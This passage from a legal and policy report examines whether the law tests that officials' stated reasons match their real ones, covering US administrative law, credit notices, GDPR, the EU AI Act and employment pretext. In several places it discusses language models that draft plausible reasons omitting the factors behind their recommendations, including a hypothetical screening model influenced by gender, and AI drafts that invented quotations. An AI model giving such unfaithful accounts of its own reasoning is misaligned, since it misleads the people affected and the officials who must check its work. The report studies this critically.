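Chief Justice Roberts (2020), in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, extended the ban on reasons given after the decision from lawyers to officials. The case concerned a programme for people who had come to the United States as children. It protected about 700,000 of them from deportation and made them eligible for work permits and some benefits. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, ended the programme on the sole ground that it was unlawful. A court found her explanation inadequate. Nine months after Duke's decision, her successor,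 Kirstjen Nielsen, let the decision stand and added new reasons, including a wish to send a message about enforcing immigration law.

Justice Kavanaugh argued that the rule limits what lawyers may say in court, not what an agency's own head may add. Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". Nielsen could have explained Duke's original reason more fully, or made a new decision with new reasons. She chose to explain the old decision, so the Court considered only the reasons Duke had relied on. It found them inadequate because Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the benefits, or how much people depended on the programme.

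Courts still apply the rule strictly. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did so in January 2026 in *Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, in an opinion by Judge Oldham (2026). A doctor had asked the department to reconsider its refusal to remove a damaging report from a national database, and had sent what he said was new evidence. The department replied that he was "not eligible for additional administrative review", although its own guidebook indicated that he was. In court, the department said that it had examined his evidence and rejected it on the merits. The judges refused to accept this explanation because the department had never given it to the doctor. One judge dissented in part and would have asked the lower court to consider the arguments first.

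The department's staff may have read the evidence and found it weak, as the department said in court. If so, its second account was the faithful one, but the court still had to disregard it.

### What the rule does not test

Suppose a federal agency runs the loan scheme from the earlier example, and refuses the applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is 41%.

| What moved the refusal | Reason in the letter | Reason given in court | Likely result |
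|---|---|---|---|
| The ratio | The ratio | The ratio | The court upholds the refusal. |
| The postcode | The ratio | The ratio | The court upholds the refusal, unless evidence about the postcode reaches it. |
| The ratio | A recent change of job | The ratio | The court ignores the ratio and sends the case back. |

In the second row, the court accepts an unfaithful reason because the agency gave it on time, and in the third it rejects the true reason because the agency gave it late. The third result is fair to the agency, which gave the applicant the wrong reason and so denied her a proper chance to answer the right one. But the court reaches that result by comparing two documents, without finding out why the agency actually refused her.

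A court applying the rule asks when the agency gave its reasons, whether the responsible body adopted them, and whether they are good enough to support the decision. This test is close to this report's definition of a defensible decision, with a time limit added. Because an agency cannot add grounds later, it has a motive to record every acceptable one when it decides. Nielsen described each of her three reasons as sufficient by itself. If Duke had listed all three in 2017, the Court would have had to consider them, whether or not all three had influenced her.

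### Why the rule survives, and who would relax it

Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, argues that the rule reflects a constitutional limit under which Congress can validly delegate power to an agency only if the agency must state its grounds for using it. A court that insists on the original grounds ensures that accountable officials, and not just the agency's lawyers, adopted them. It also encourages regular and rational decisions by making reason-giving a habit. In *Regents*, Roberts added that the rule lets the public respond to the real decision in good time, spares courts from chasing "a moving target", and gives people confidence that the reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit.

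*Chenery Unmasked* objects that late reasons are sometimes sensible and that an absolute ban on them was a mistake. It argues that judges have responded by "cheating on Chenery", letting late reasons in while claiming to follow the rule, which makes the law confusing. It proposes an openly flexible approach. It also disagrees with Stack about where the rule comes from. If the Constitution requires agencies to state their grounds, as Stack argues, judges have little freedom to relax the rule. *Chenery Unmasked* treats the rule as something judges invented for practical reasons and may therefore revise.

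A flexible approach would have helped the agency in the third row of the table and might have avoided a second round of proceedings. But judges would have to decide which reasons given after the decision to trust, often with little evidence beyond the agency's word.

*Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, raises a different challenge to the *Chenery* rule. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but now they must find the law's single best meaning themselves. *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), a commentary by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, discusses a case in which Judge Henderson of the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that there was reason to think the rule no longer covers pure questions of what a law means. She did not have to decide, because the court found that the EPA had given the disputed reason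 at the time. A judge in another case noted the same tension in a footnote, and a third judge concluded that the rule did not limit the arguments he could consider about a law's meaning.

These doubts are consistent with the reasoning in the 1943 decision. If courts alone decide what a law means, a judge who supplies the right meaning does not take over the role of the agency, just as an appeal court does not take over the role of a lower court when it corrects a legal error. By the same reasoning, the rule still applies to decisions that depend on facts and discretion, such as whether a claimant left a job for a good reason. Those are also the decisions for which agencies are most likely to want large numbers of written reasons.

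### When a court looks behind the reasons

American courts have usually declined to question officials about their thinking, a practice they trace to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941). Under the Court's decision in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning an official who made findings at the time of the decision. If the official made no findings, questioning may be the only way to review the decision. An official who signs a full set of reasons when making the decision therefore gains some protection from questions about where those reasons came from.

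The Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows how much evidence it takes to overcome that protection. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the national census. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

Soon after opponents sued, the Secretary filed an extra memo disclosing that he had been considering the question for some time, and that his department had asked whether the Department of Justice would request it. The government then agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record. They showed that the Secretary had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted it, but saw it as his task to "find the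 best rationale". The director first tried two other offices without success. The Department of Justice showed interest only after the Secretary personally contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter requesting the data.

The Supreme Court found the decision reasonable and reasonably explained, but sent it back because the voting rights reason "seems to have been contrived". In this report's terms, the decision would have been defensible on its stated reasons, but the Court rejected it because they were not the real ones. The Court wrote that requiring reasons is meant to make agencies offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". Justice Thomas disagreed with this part of the ruling, writing that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

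The exception is narrow. The Court repeated that judges may not reject an agency's stated reasons just because it may also have had unstated ones, and it accepted that politics routinely influences policy. The voting rights reason failed because it was the only one given and seemed to have played almost no part in the decision. Omitting a factor that mattered makes the reasons unfaithful but not unlawful under this test. The decision may still be unlawful if another law forbids considering that factor, as with race.

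The case also depended on written records. The challengers could show a mismatch because people had written emails and memos while looking for a reason, and because the Secretary's own filing had disclosed part of what happened. An official who asks a language model for the best rationale might leave only a prompt, which the agency may not keep.

### Late reasons in England, personal attention in Australia

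English courts are more willing to read late reasons, but they look more closely at whether those reasons explain the original ones or replace them. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov*, reported in 1996, a London council refused a family housing help and later filed a sworn statement from its officer that gave different reasons from those in its letter. The Court of Appeal set the refusal aside and said that such evidence may clarify the original reasons and, in exceptional cases, correct or add to them, but should not fundamentally change them.

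In *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), the High Court listed what judges should consider before accepting late reasons: whether the new reasons are consistent with the old ones, whether they are clearly the ones the decision-makers had at the time, and whether there is a real risk that somebody composed them afterwards to support the result. Delay in giving the reasons counts against them, as does giving them after a lawsuit has begun.

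These questions come closer to testing faithfulness than the American rule does, because a judge has to consider whether a reason given late was really a reason for the original decision. But judges ask them only about late reasons, so a false reason in the first letter does not prompt the same inquiry.

Australian courts have gone further by examining whether the decision-maker thought about the case. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a federal minister had to consider written representations before deciding whether to protect land in South Australia that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred. He relied on a summary instead. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) quotes two of the judges. Justice Burchett wrote that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues raised by these documents". Staff could help him find out what the documents contained, but he could not simply adopt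 their view of its worth. Justice Kiefel wrote that a minister who read only a summary would be considering "someone else's view" of the representations.

The duty in *Tickner* came from the wording of a particular law, but Australian courts have applied similar duties elsewhere. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), a minister had cancelled two men's visas. The material ran to more than 700 pages, and the evidence showed that he had spent no more than 43 minutes on the two cases combined. The court inferred from the amount of material and the time spent that he could not have given the cases proper consideration.

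Pasquale thinks making a minister read every page would be too strict, but would require the minister to personally consider arguments that could decide the case. Under a duty like this, the AI summaries of asylum interviews described earlier would be open to challenge if caseworkers read nothing else, even if every summary were accurate.

A minister can meet the Australian duty and still give reasons that are not faithful. He could read all 700 pages, decide on a ground the law forbids, and sign a statement that cites a permitted one. He would have given the case the attention the duty requires, but his stated reasons would be a rationalization.

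### A draft in five minutes

Nevada has planned to use a language model in appeals over unemployment benefits. According to the reports Pasquale quotes, a Google system would read hearing transcripts and evidence, then recommend approving, denying or changing a claim and provide its analysis. An official called a referee would review each recommendation and, if they agreed, sign and issue it as the decision. If they disagreed, they would revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The state expected the time per ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale still described this as a plan in November 2025.

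The *Chenery* rule does not bind a state agency, but it shows how little a timing test would achieve here. The reasons would exist before the decision took effect, and a responsible official would have adopted them by signing. They would probably also be adequate if the draft cited the right law and matched the evidence. A court could find all of this even if the referee had skimmed the draft and noticed nothing obviously wrong.

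In that situation, the model's recommendation would have influenced the referee, and that recommendation would have depended on unknown features of the file. The experiments described earlier give little assurance that the model's analysis would mention those features. Arvind Salem's essay *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) makes the same point about federal agencies and compares the problem with pretext, the legal term for a stated reason that hides the real one.

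The procedure also favours agreement. A referee who accepts a draft only has to sign it, while one who disagrees has to rewrite it and triggers an investigation. An appeal may not correct a factual mistake in the draft. Experts quoted in the reports warned that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

Staff of two US federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Checking those orders against the statute and the case file would have caught the errors. The same check would not catch an accurate draft that omits the factors that influenced the recommendation.

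### Federal rules written by machine

Language models could also draft regulations, which affect far more people than a single benefit ruling. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis describe a 2025 proposal by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting body, to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. A person would have spent 12 minutes reviewing each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second on each public comment. The expected surge in rule changes had not appeared when Ascher and Lewis wrote.

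*Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) discusses a report by the news organization ProPublica that the Department of Transportation intended to have Google's Gemini do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel expected a draft rule to take no more than 20 minutes and wanted rules that were "good enough". A supporter of the plan described the detailed justifications that accompany rules as "word salad". Someone who sees the reasons for a rule as filler to satisfy a court has little motive to make them faithful.

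It is uncertain how far these plans have gone. In June 2026, The Regulatory Review's essay still called it unclear whether and how agencies might rely on AI-generated information in regulatory decisions. Ascher says the argument that an agency breaks the law if it only proofreads a model's output is untested. Some uses are more modest, such as the Environmental Protection Agency's announced plan to use AI to sort public comments under human supervision.

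### The case for a human reasoner

Pasquale argues that many public decisions need a human being to reason through them, and that a text containing reasons is not enough. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as granting a fishing licence, as long as a person can hear an appeal. For other decisions, he thinks an official owes the applicant real engagement with their arguments.

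Pasquale rejects the comparison, often made by supporters of AI drafting, between a model and a law clerk who writes a memo for a judge. He argues that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has some experience of, while a model predicts words. Even a clerk's summary would not be enough where the law requires the decision-maker to consider a case personally, as in *Tickner*. Pasquale also reads the word "articulate" in *State Farm* as a sign that US law expects thought, not merely a rationale.

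That last argument depends heavily on one word. The Supreme Court used it in a case about seatbelts and airbags, where nobody doubted that people had written the explanation, and American courts have otherwise avoided examining how officials think. British and Australian law offers more support. Pasquale cites the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng, who notes that courts in both countries may overturn a decision if an official relied so heavily on technology that they failed to use their own discretion. Ng also notes that US law has no such doctrine.

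People do not always give faithful reasons either, as the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's article showed. The better argument for having a human do the reasoning is that a referee who has listened to a claimant, rather than only signing the decision, can change their mind, ask a question that the file does not answer, and later testify about what happened.

The legal scholar Adam Samaha is less troubled by *rubber-stamping*, in which an official approves someone else's decision with little or no scrutiny. Pasquale reports that Samaha finds justifications for it beyond self-interest. For example, it may be part of a system designed to reach good decisions at a tolerable cost, or an imperfect adaptation to legal constraints and heavy workloads. If experienced staff prepare a file well, a busy superior who studies it again may delay the decision without improving it.

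That defence depends on the quality of what the superior approves. A department can learn over the years which of its staff prepare files well. It would need similar evidence about a model, including how it handles the unusual cases in which a claimant most needs someone to notice a problem.

Samaha considers "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials had thought about their decisions, but he has doubts because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, audits cost money, and the people who want them often lack the power to impose them. *Carrascalao* suggests that verification is manageable in extreme cases, since an agency could record how long a referee had a file open and how often referees change a draft. But officials who know that an auditor counts minutes can leave a file open without reading it.

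### Tests that courts could apply

In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese would let agencies rely on AI if they can show that it works. For a specific task that recurs often, an agency can compare the system's results with real outcomes or with human decisions. Coglianese thinks that deliberately refusing to use a system that does better than people would almost certainly be unlawful.

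He treats one-off policy decisions differently. When he asked ChatGPT about the national limit for ozone, it confidently recommended cutting the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60 and gave plausible reasons. An agency cannot validate that answer by counting how often similar answers were right, because it sets only one national limit. The agency would still have to compare the likely effects of the alternatives as usual.

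Ascher and Lewis would also require agencies to justify their choice of model, their prompts, and their trust in the output. They read existing law as requiring, at a minimum, that officials themselves deliberate, consider significant public comments, and remain open to changing their minds. A federal appeals court has said that officials may fail in their duty to consider comments if they rely on "severely skewed" staff summaries, and Ascher and Lewis see the same danger in a model's summaries. They argue that if an agency rubber-stamps a model's choice, a court may find that its reasons were contrived, as in the census case.

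Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, propose three factors for deciding how closely a court should look, none of them decisive alone. Scrutiny should increase when Congress has given the agency broad discretion over questions of value, when AI drafts or analyses rather than finds documents, and when the subject affects people's rights or safety.

These writers focus mainly on federal agencies, and mostly on regulations, but applying their tests to Nevada's planned appeals system shows how the tests differ.

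| Proposal | What a court would ask | How the Nevada plan might do |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquale | Did the referee personally think through the claimant's arguments? | It would fail if the referee only checked the draft. |
| Coglianese | Has the agency shown that the system performs this task well? | It could pass, because many similar appeals would allow testing. |
| Ascher and Lewis | Did the agency justify the tool, and did an official deliberate? | Five minutes per ruling would be poor evidence of deliberation. |
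| Orbea and Froude | How much discretion is involved, what did the AI do, and what is at stake? | It would attract close review, because the AI drafts the decision and a person's benefits depend on it. |

Coglianese's test is the easiest to apply to large numbers of cases, and it could reveal a system that wrongly denies benefits. But because it measures results, it could miss a system that matches experienced referees in 95% of appeals while its drafts misstate why it recommended each outcome. *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, similarly concludes that an agency issuing regulations could probably satisfy a court with information about how it designed, trained and tested its model, but would sometimes fail to meet the law's goals of openness, accountability and rationality. The article recommends more public scrutiny of models after a rule takes effect.

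Ascher and Lewis's comparison with the census case comes closest to testing faithfulness, but the officials in that case went looking for a reason. A Nevada referee might sincerely believe the model's draft, and there would be no intent to deceive, yet the stated reasons could still differ from what produced the recommendation. A rule that requires a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour is poorly suited to a false reason that nobody invented on purpose.

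Salem argues that courts should not extend to AI the patience they show towards human officials. Judges check procedures because they cannot avoid human decision-makers or see into their minds, but an agency can choose not to use a model. He adds that oaths of office and whistleblower protections encourage officials to be candid. A referee who signs a draft still has those obligations and protections, but cannot reveal why the model recommended a denial if they don't know.

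A claimant who suspected that the draft was unfaithful would need evidence from the system itself, such as the result of a counterfactual test. Under the American approach, a court would normally stay within the existing file and order a search beyond it only after a strong showing that something was wrong. The claimant would have trouble making that showing without the evidence the search was meant to find.

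## Laws that ask for the factors actually used

A private lender's stated reasons for a decision in the United States must match the way it made the decision, a duty that the *Chenery* rule does not impose on federal agencies. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an *adverse action notice* that states specific reasons or tells her that she may ask for them. European data protection law creates a similar duty for some automated decisions. US employment law deals with false reasons indirectly, by letting a jury treat them as evidence of discrimination.

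### Credit refusals in the United States

The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules on refusal notices, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender based the refusal on a scoring system, it may cite only factors that the system scored. It must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the factor's connection with creditworthiness would be unclear to the applicant.

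The rule separates faithful reasons from unfaithful ones in the four versions of the invented lender's record, regardless of what the lender's policy permits.

| Version of the loan record | Does the notice comply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Defensible and faithful | Yes | A ratio above 40% triggers an automatic refusal, and the lender must disclose any fact that does so. |
| Defensible only | No | The postcode was a principal reason, and the notice omits it. |
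| Faithful only | Yes | The notice names the deciding factor, although using it breaks the lender's policy and may break other laws. |
| Neither | No | The model never scored job changes. |

The duty does not fully require faithful reasons, because it covers only the principal ones. The interpretation sets no maximum but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Suppose an applicant scores 596 after losing 20 points on each of four factors and 5 on her postcode. She would have passed with 601 without the postcode deduction, but a lender that lists the four largest deductions would not mention it. A lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. "Place of residence" would probably be enough for the applicant in the original example, who would not learn that it lowered her score by 45 points.

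Lenders have some choice in how they pick the principal reasons. They may compare a refused applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose she lost 10 points for her debt ratio, and the average loss among all applicants is 12. Compared with all applicants, she did better than average, so the ratio would not appear in her notice.

This works well for a scorecard that adds and subtracts points, but less well when factors interact. A model might deduct 40 points only if an applicant has both a high ratio and a certain postcode, so changing either fact restores all 40 points. One method might attribute the whole deduction to the ratio, another to the postcode, and a third might split it between them. A lender that prefers to cite the ratio could look for a method that ranks it first, much as a company can choose a surrogate that looks fair.

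When an application fails at the scoring stage, the reasons in the notice must come from the score, even if the loan officer signs off on the decision. The lender might argue that the officer made the decision and that the notice is accurate, because the reasons for a person's decision must relate to the factors that person actually reviewed, and she reviewed only the ratio. But even if the model had passed the file to her as a borderline case, the notice would need reasons from both stages.

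### What remains of the federal rules

The notice rule remains in force, although the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, including two on refusals by algorithm. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) had said that using a complex algorithm does not excuse lenders from giving specific reasons. CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) had said that ticking a reason on the official sample form is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal one, and that a broad label such as "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

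The withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave the same general grounds for all 67 documents. The bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies, and it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require. It said it might reissue some of the documents. Consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in litigation, as the advocacy group NCLC (2025) explains.

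Two industry lawyers, Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular conflicted with existing law and created uncertainty. Their criticism is somewhat persuasive on the demand for extra detail, since the official interpretation accepts a reason as short as "length of residence". It is weak on the warning about sample forms, because the forms' instructions, reproduced on CustomsMobile, already state that a lender cannot comply by ticking a listed reason that was not a factor "actually used".

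The bureau then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to refusal notices. The largest removes *disparate impact*, the principle that a neutral practice can be unlawful because it burdens one group much more than others. Two organizations sued to challenge the amendments on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

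Accurate notices matter more while those amendments stand. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. If a lender used an applicant's place of residence but her notice mentions only her debt ratio, she has no reason to ask why the lender considered where she lives.

### Proving that a credit notice is false

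A refused applicant can sue the lender for damages, and federal regulators and state attorneys general can also act. The best evidence would be the points deducted for each field, or a second run of the model with a different postcode. Someone challenging a federal agency's decision must usually rely on the agency's own file, but an applicant suing a private lender can normally demand relevant internal documents. She first needs some reason to doubt the lender's letter, though, and the only figure in it is correct. Lenders generally have to keep application records for 25 months, but the same version of the model may no longer be running.

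Regulation B excuses mechanical, electronic or clerical errors if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to prevent them. The hypothetical lender would struggle to use this defence because it gave its drafting model a list of permitted grounds but not the points, so the model could not identify the principal reason.

Courts have applied the accuracy requirement to paper forms. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court ruled against a lender that had ticked "credit references are insufficient" when its concerns included the applicant's short credit history. Enforcement involving AI is less common. In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest Operations for $2.5 million over allegations that included unfair AI underwriting and inaccurate refusal notices. Because the case settled, no court decided how closely a notice must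 follow a complex model.

### The procedure actually applied

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing further, and Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

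The dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Court held that a person subject to an automated decision may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a formula or a description of every step is not enough. The person must be able to tell which of her data the company used. If the actual assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had reported, the company also had to explain how it reached the actual result.

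If the applicant lived in the EU and asked how the lender had reached its decision, the refusal sentence about the debt ratio would fail this test because it describes a procedure the lender did not apply.

The Court added that a national judge could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual test, but the company may be able to choose which change to describe. Suppose five more years in her job would have earned the refused applicant 20 points, raising her score to 605, above the pass mark. The lender could then truthfully say, "With five more years in your job, you would have been approved," without mentioning her postcode in that explanation. It would still have to make clear that it had used her postcode, but the judgment does not expressly require it to rank the factors by importance.

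The Vienna court had also asked whether the explanation must be detailed enough for the woman to check it. Its expert thought she would need the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt these requirements. It ruled that a company claiming trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with EU law. A regulator or judge can use this procedure to compare the explanation with the actual calculation, even if the applicant never sees the calculation.

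The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the invented lender would probably cite its loan officer's signature as evidence of human involvement. That argument may fail, because in *SCHUFA* (2023) the same Court held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An officer who checks one figure after the model has refused the loan adds little judgment of her own.

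An applicant can go to court or complain to a data protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs. The Austrian case shows that the right has been worth litigating, but that litigation can be slow. More than five years passed between the first ruling in the woman's favour and the Court of Justice's answer, and the Vienna court still had to apply that answer to her case.

### Logs and notices from 2027

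The EU's AI Act adds record-keeping duties that could supply some of the missing evidence. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system. For most systems, the article does not list what fields a log must contain, so a log could comply without showing how much the postcode counted. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to tell people that they are subject to one, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short compared with the length of the Austrian dispute, though financial law often requires banks to keep records for longer.

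Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the system's output even if a person made the final choice, so it would still apply if a loan officer signed off on the decision. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The invented lender's letter would not satisfy Article 86 because it does not mention the model. Omitting the postcode should also be a breach, since the postcode decided the outcome, but Article 86 does not refer explicitly, as the GDPR judgment does, to what the organization "actually applied".

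None of this has been tested in practice. The EU postponed the main high-risk rules in July 2026, a few days before they were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, including credit scoring. Articles 12 and 26 follow that timetable.

The start date for Article 86 is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the duties in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on one reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that the right to an explanation is delayed too.

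The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is a law that covers both lending and hiring. An organization that lets an automated system materially influence an adverse decision must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days. It must keep records for at least three years. On request, it must also tell people the system's name and version and the categories of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied this information. The law does not require a list of the factors that influenced the decision. An employer could disclose that it used a screening model and "application data" without revealing which detail led to the rejection.

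The Colorado law also lets people request a human review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have access to the principal factors behind the system's output, and not simply default to that output. The invented lender's officer would fail all three requirements if she looked only at one payslip figure and a drafted sentence. But the law exempts tools used solely to draft or summarize information for human review, so it might cover the lender's scoring model but not the language model that wrote the reason.

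Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties. They begin on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

### False reasons in employment cases

US federal law does not generally require employers to tell applicants why they were rejected. But it forbids discrimination, and an employer's false reason for a rejection can help prove discrimination.

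An employer might use a language model to screen applicants for a payroll job, with an advertisement that says five years' experience is preferred. The model rejects a man with four years' experience, and the file reads "Less than five years' payroll experience." A recruiter confirms the figure and signs off. The model would have offered an interview if the same résumé had carried a woman's name, a preference in the same direction as the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found. The record is defensible but not faithful, because it omits the effect of gender on the decision.

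Courts often analyse such claims with the steps in the Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973):

1. The applicant shows that he was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with similar qualifications. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups face no heavier burden than anyone else.
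2. The employer states a lawful reason for the rejection.
3. The applicant tries to prove that this reason is a *pretext*, a false reason that hides discrimination.

A defensible record is enough for the second step. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the employer must produce evidence of a lawful reason, but need not persuade the court that it actually acted for that reason. The burden of proving discrimination stays with the applicant throughout.

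The third step does test whether the stated reason was the real one. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), a company dismissed Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, saying he had kept poor staff attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that his records were accurate and that a manager involved in the dismissal had called him too old for the job. A jury found for him, an appeals court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court restored it. The Court held that if a jury has heard a basic case of discrimination and disbelieves the employer's explanation, it may infer discrimination without further evidence.

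The jury does not have to draw that inference. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an employer does not automatically lose because its stated reason was false, since it might have been hiding something other than discrimination, such as a personal grudge. In *Reeves*, the Court added that an employer could still win without a jury verdict if, for example, the evidence conclusively showed that its real reason was not discriminatory. Giving an unfaithful reason can therefore violate US credit law in itself, while in employment law it is evidence of a violation.

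Changing reasons can count against an employer too. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), a federal appeals court treated the company's different explanations for not hiring an applicant as evidence of pretext. An employer that generates twenty draft reasons and files one might have to hand over the other nineteen in a lawsuit. If they cite different grounds, the applicant could argue that the employer was looking for a justification, and the employer could answer that language models vary their output at random. Treating changed explanations as evidence of pretext also gives employers a motive to repeat their first explanation, whether or not it was faithful.

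To show that experience was a pretext, the rejected man could look for women with four years' experience whom the employer had interviewed. He could also ask to have the model rerun with a woman's name on his résumé. Before suing, he would normally have to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws. But he may never suspect that his sex mattered, and he would have even less to question if the employer gave no reason.

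Even a successful counterfactual test might not settle the case. Federal appeals courts often ask whether an employer honestly believed its stated reason, and the recruiter sincerely believed the man lacked experience. This type of discrimination claim also usually depends on motive. The Supreme Court has not decided how to assess motive when a model responds to an applicant's sex and the person who signs the rejection doesn't know it.

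The leading pretext cases all concern human decision-makers. In May 2025, in a prominent lawsuit over AI screening, a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval for age discrimination claims about Workday's hiring software to proceed as a collective action. Those claims concern the software's effect on older applicants. New York City's mandatory audits of hiring tools also compare how different groups fare. Neither the lawsuit nor the audits require anyone to check whether the reason in an individual applicant's file was the real one.

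## Complete paperwork and failed decisions

An organization can keep a complete file on every decision, satisfy its reviewers for years and still decide badly. Sociologists explained how this happens long before AI systems began drafting the reasons for decisions.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt formal structures, such as planning departments and evaluation procedures, partly because outsiders expect them. The structures bring in money and support whether or not they improve the work. When an expected procedure gets in the way of the work, an organization tends to keep the procedure officially but stop following it closely in practice. Meyer and Rowan called this *decoupling*, and it gives managers a reason to avoid close inspection.

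The accounting scholar Michael Power applied a similar idea to auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997). An auditor who cannot inspect every loan may instead check whether the lender has a system for controlling loans. Power worried that such audits reassure the public while revealing little about the loans.

Lauren Edelman, who studied law and organizations, found the same substitution in court. US employers responded to vague discrimination laws by creating grievance procedures and written policies, and judges came to treat these as signs that an employer obeyed the law. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), her study with colleagues of federal employment rulings from 1965 to 1999, found that this deference grew.

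In each account, a reviewer accepts evidence about a procedure in place of evidence about a decision. That evidence can mislead because nobody looked at the case, because somebody looked and then wrote something false, or because the form had the wrong question on it, so honest answers missed the problem. Real failures often have more than one of these causes.

### An aircraft that everyone thought was safe

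On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had compiled the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the official inquiry in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

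*The Nimrod Review*, the inquiry report by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the main dangers. According to the paperwork, specialists had listed the hazards, assessed them and obtained independent advice. But BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and gave the ministry the misleading impression that it had finished. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

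The reviewers accepted the work largely because they already believed its conclusion. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, and the people involved assumed it was "safe anyway". The safety case was therefore close to a rationalization, because the people who wrote it were collecting support for a view they already held because of the aircraft's history.

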